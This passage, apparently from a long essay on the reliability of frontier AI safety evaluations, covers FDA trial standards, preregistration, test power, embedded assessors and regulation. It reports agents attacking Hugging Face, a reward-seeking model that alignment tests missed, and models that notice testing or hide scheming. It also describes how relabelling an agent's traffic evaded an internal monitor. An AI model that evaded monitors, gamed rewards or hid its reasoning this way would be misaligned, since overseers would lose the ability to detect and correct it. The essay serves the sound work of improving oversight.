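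The wording of the main claim also affects how confident a developer can be in it. It is hard to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk. A developer could be more confident that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%, and the people deciding on the release would then know how much risk they were accepting.

### One drug trial plus other evidence

American drug regulators have also had to decide when one study is enough. Since 1997, the law has allowed the FDA to accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, but the agency's usual standard was two trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Makary was then the agency's commissioner and Prasad headed its centre for biological products, but both have since left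 those posts.

The FDA followed with its draft guidance in June. According to an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft leaves the legal standard unchanged but makes the former exception the starting point. The draft isn't binding, and the comment period ran until 22 September.

The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drug approvals were already most commonly based on one study. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, the legal scholar Patricia Zettler describes earlier complaints that the agency relied on single trials too often and set its approval standard too low.

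Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces false positives. A drug with no effect has a 250-in-10,000 chance of succeeding in one trial, but only about 6 in 10,000 of succeeding in two, assuming the trials are independent. With a 1% chance of a shared flaw that made both trials succeed, the second figure would be about 106 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary argue that knowledge of how a drug works, along with its measured effects on the body, can now provide much of the assurance that a second trial once did.

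How much one trial can prove also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If only 10% of the drugs tested work, and a trial has 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, 20% of successful trials will be for drugs that don't work. If half of the drugs work, that figure falls to about 3%. The FDA therefore warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient when there was little prior reason to expect a drug to work. It will accept more uncertainty for a deadly disease with no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug would do more harm.

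An AI developer can't simply copy this standard, because the burden of proof falls on opposite sides in drug trials and tests for dangerous capabilities. A drug company has to show that its product works, so a weak trial usually counts against approval. A weak capability test usually finds nothing, which can look like evidence for release. To put the same burden on an AI developer, a regulator would have to require evidence that the danger is below a set limit.

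Drug companies face a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The FDA points out that similar results could mean either that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did. An evaluator who finds no difference between a new model and an older, safer one likewise has to ask whether the test could have detected a difference.

The one-trial default is also about whether a drug works, while an AI safety test is closer to a test for side effects. The FDA notes that a trial can be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or short to show that it is safe, so the company may need to run another.

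Confirmatory evidence is also likely to be weaker for an AI model than for a drug. The FDA may accept results from similar drugs, or evidence that a drug corrects the known cause of a disease. An AI developer can point to earlier models, but a new model may be dangerous because it differs from them. Biologists also understand some single-gene diseases better than anyone understands how a model's abilities arise.

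The FDA also makes the final decision on a drug company's evidence, rather than leaving it to the company. It asks companies to discuss the design of a single trial, and the evidence that will support it, before the trial begins.

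## What can be arranged beforehand so that a single test says more?

A drug company can agree on a trial's design with the FDA before it recruits anyone. An evaluator who will get only one session with a model has at least as much reason to plan, because there may be no chance to fix a mistake. Each precaution addresses only some kinds of error. Better elicitation, for example, reduces bias but doesn't make the results of ten runs any less noisy.

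### Fixing the rules before the results

An evaluator preregisters a test by publishing a dated plan, or depositing it with an outsider, before seeing any results. The plan specifies the primary outcome, the scoring rules, the analysis and what the developer will do after each possible result.

Choosing the analysis before the test stops anyone from picking one because they like its result. Suppose three defensible analyses would each flag a dangerous model 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a developer who can publish any of the three will find at least one that clears the model 27% of the time. If they always err together, the figure is 10%. For analyses of the same data, it is usually somewhere in between.

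If METR (2026) had committed in advance to counting every detected cheat by GPT-5.6 Sol as a failure, its main result would have been 11.3 hours. Committing to that rule early wouldn't have made the figure right, so a good plan names one main rule and promises to report the results under the alternatives too. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A public plan limits what such a review can remove, because readers will notice if a promised result is missing.

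Writing down what each result would mean can also show that a test isn't worth running. If a developer would release the model whether it succeeded zero, five or ten times out of ten, the test can't affect the release. METR also argues for deciding early which results would trigger safeguards, because filters for dangerous requests probably take months to build. A developer that starts building them only after an alarming result will have to delay the model or release it with a rushed filter.

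Evaluators can't foresee everything when they plan a test, and none planned for agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. When something unexpected forces a change to the plan, they can record what changed and when, so that readers know which decisions were made after seeing the data.

### Ten people and one task

A pilot is a small rehearsal, mainly useful for replacing guesses about base rates with data. Active Site's planners expected 58.5% of internet users to succeed at assembling DNA, but 18% did. A pilot with ten volunteers attempting only that task would probably have exposed the mistake. The chance of three or fewer succeeding is 7% at the predicted rate and 91% at the actual rate. The planners could then have recruited more people or chosen a primary outcome that more people would reach.

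Ten volunteers are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If two of them succeed, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They also can't take part in the main trial, because they've already seen the task.

For a test without participants, the evaluator can rehearse the test on an older model. The rehearsal will catch a token limit that is too low, a network that isn't sealed, or a program that misreads answers, as Singapore's did, but it will miss faults in parts of the test that only a stronger model reaches.

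Full trials can serve as pilots for later ones. METR points out that the Active Site trial established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The next team can plan around 6.6% of these novices finishing instead of 18.8%.

### One budget, four designs

An evaluator can schedule small repeats during the session, each to measure a different source of error. Running some tasks twice measures run-to-run noise. Having a second grader score a fifth of the transcripts, without seeing the first grader's scores, shows how much the graders disagree. Running the same 20 tasks on the first and last days can reveal that the developer has changed the checkpoint or that a busy server has started cutting runs short.

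The larger decision is how to divide the money. Suppose an evaluator has $30,000 and each run costs $85, the price UK AISI gave for two earlier Claude models on its simulated networks. The other figures in this example are invented. Each scaffold costs $2,000 to set up, and each team costs $5,000 in staff time. The choice of team typically moves a score by 8 points, the choice of scaffold by 12, a single task by 30 and a single run by 34. Dividing each variance by the number of teams, scaffolds, tasks or runs and adding the results gives the following errors.

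| Design | Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One team, one scaffold, 54 tasks run five times each | 270 | 15.1 points |
| One team, one scaffold, 270 tasks run once each | 270 | 14.7 points |
| One team, four scaffolds, the same 50 tasks in each | 200 | 11.1 points |
| Two teams with two scaffolds each, the same 35 tasks in all four | 140 | 10.1 points |

The last design has the smallest error and uses about half as many runs as the first. But if the choice of team moved the score by only 2 points, the design with a second team would have an error of 8.5 points, slightly worse than the 8.0 for one team with four scaffolds. Nobody has measured how much the choice of team affects scores on a dangerous capability, so an evaluator would have to guess the size of the effect.

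Attackers will use whichever scaffold works best, so the evaluator should report the highest score as well as the average. But the highest score is partly luck. Even if the four scaffolds in the third design were equally good, run-to-run noise would make the highest score about 5 points too high on average. The evaluator can correct for this by reserving part of the budget to retest the winning scaffold on new tasks.

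A second team can also help estimate what both teams missed. Suppose two teams separately search the same transcripts for serious misbehaviour. One finds 20 cases and the other finds 15, with 10 cases on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so if the searches were independent, its 15 cases are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. The two lists cover 25 different cases, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate will be too low if some cases are harder than others for both teams to find.

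### Giving the test something to find

How much a clean result means depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a danger that is present. To measure power, researchers can train a dangerous skill or a kind of misbehaviour into several models and mix them with ordinary ones, and evaluators then test them all without knowing which are which. If the test flags ten planted models out of ten, its power for that kind of danger is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Showing a power of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 detections out of 29. Evaluators can also estimate the false-alarm rate from the share of ordinary models that the test flags.

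One known miss suggests why this is worth doing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that tended to pursue reward for its own sake. The model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment. One miss isn't enough to establish a miss rate, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate is tiny.

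Planted misbehaviour may be cruder than what a model develops by itself, so a test's measured power to detect it could be too high. Evaluators can check capability tests more easily, by submitting a known correct solution to every task and confirming that the grader accepts it. This would catch faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't measure how well the evaluator elicits the model's capabilities.

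### What to keep afterwards

Someone who has the transcripts can regrade them and find scoring errors. If they also have the model snapshot and the test environment, they can rerun tasks or try a better scaffold. Unused tasks let them test later models on questions that haven't leaked.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators from METR and Redwood had the transcripts but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, says the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Better readers could redo that analysis from the same records, but without the model,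 nobody can find out whether it would have attacked under different instructions.

A test environment that includes the live internet can be harder to preserve than a model. In one evaluation, Anthropic instead used a fixed index of about 100,000 human-checked web documents, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Later models can search the same pages, though the test becomes less like real browsing as the index ages.

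Reserving tasks makes the current test less precise but lets a later evaluator detect a leak. An evaluator who writes 60 tasks and seals 20 of them, chosen at random, increases the standard error by about 22%. If next year's model scores 80% on the 40 used tasks and 50% on the 20 sealed ones, the 30-point gap is more than twice its standard error of about 13 points, and the most likely explanation is that the model has seen some of the used tasks.

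These arrangements conflict with security. A model with its safeguards off is dangerous to store, and attackers can use a transcript of a successful attack as instructions for the next one. OpenAI had an understandable reason to encrypt the prototype that led the July attack.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for research papers: the strength of a safety claim depends on who can check it. If publishing the prompts, code and scoring rules would do no serious harm, the researchers publish them. If publication is too risky, approved reviewers examine the material in confidence, and the paper can make a strong but qualified claim. If confidential review is also impossible, the researchers may describe the test but can't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

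That last rule would be hard on a team that had tested a biological capability carefully but couldn't show its work to anyone. The rule still seems worthwhile to me, because it gives the team a reason to find a reviewer with the right security clearance. Vishwarupe and colleagues give Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the present gap. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outsiders published evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key sections and other researchers can't reproduce the main safety claims.

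### Trials that don't wait for a release

A laboratory trial with human participants takes many weeks, but a developer may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks can be trusted.

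METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to give participants one more model to use. Measuring each model separately, however, requires more participants to keep the same precision. Splitting 150 people into three equal groups instead of two raises the standard error of any comparison between two groups by about 22%.

The proposal requires that the developer be able to reverse the release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a developer that keeps the weights private can tighten the safeguards. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails if the weights are published or if a single attack in those months would be catastrophic.

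The gap could also be longer than a few months. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. At that speed, if a model were released just after one trial began, the next trial would start six months later and its results would take roughly another eight months. Experienced teams could shorten this delay. For periods when evidence is needed constantly, METR suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear.

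### Testing while the model is still learning

A trial after release comes too late if the harm happens before release. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face attack that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He wants outsiders to test models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that a test of the final version couldn't have caught an incident that arose much earlier. Apollo offers this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates of the attack support it.

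Some evidence also disappears during training. Charnock and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage. Scheming can also become more common and then become hidden if the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently, so a test of the final version would miss the rise.

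Testing checkpoints needn't delay a release, since evaluators can work while training continues. It creates more chances for a false alarm, so the plan should define in advance what pattern across checkpoints would count as a warning. The developer also must not keep adjusting the training until the model passes, because the results would then measure how well the model had adapted to the test. Sealed tasks reduce this risk, but only a test of the finished product can show how well its safeguards work.

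### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders need more than ordinary access to a model to do much of this, and a few have begun working inside the companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws found, which no amount of testing through an outside connection would have exposed. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor.

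In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. Anthropic has since arranged employee-like access for assessors from one firm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

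Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

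Critics say this falls short of what Altman pledged. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about its own terms, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,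 welcomes the agreements, which he says nobody forced on OpenAI, but insists that they don't fulfil the pledge.

If OpenAI declines a request for records, readers can't tell whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report couldn't cover a model like the prototype behind the July attack. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

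Six weeks is still about 30 working days, which is enough time to debug a test and run it again. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra. The four assessors mostly cover different subjects, so their reports won't show how much evaluators disagree. Apollo and METR, however, will both look for misbehaviour in training. If OpenAI gave them the same sample of transcripts, they could compare the cases they found and estimate how many both had missed.

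Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment to fixed visits because internal systems change quickly, and because a developer that chooses when to invite assessors may do so when it expects a good report. Assessors who stay for years may grow too close to the developer, so the paper suggests that their colleagues elsewhere review their findings.

### What laws and standards add

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match what likely attackers could do. This requirement addresses bias rather than random error.

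The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model. This ensures an outside test but doesn't by itself make the result more precise. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similar safety. When tests are small or noisy, two models can score alike even though one is much more dangerous, so unreliable tests can help exempt a dangerous model from outside evaluation.

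Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. The audit can reveal that a developer broke its own published rules, but a developer could pass after running a test just ten times if its rules called for no more.

Reporting standards instead help readers judge a test after it has been run. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to list every safety claim with its scope, its evidence and any uncertainty from limited access or a changed checkpoint. They designed the list to fit STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Such a list makes unreported errors easier to notice, but it can't reduce the errors themselves.

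*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, if an evaluator cleared a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the clearance would end when the developer gave it a browser. The paper also recommends making audit procedures reproducible wherever feasible, which would let a new team repeat the test under the new conditions.
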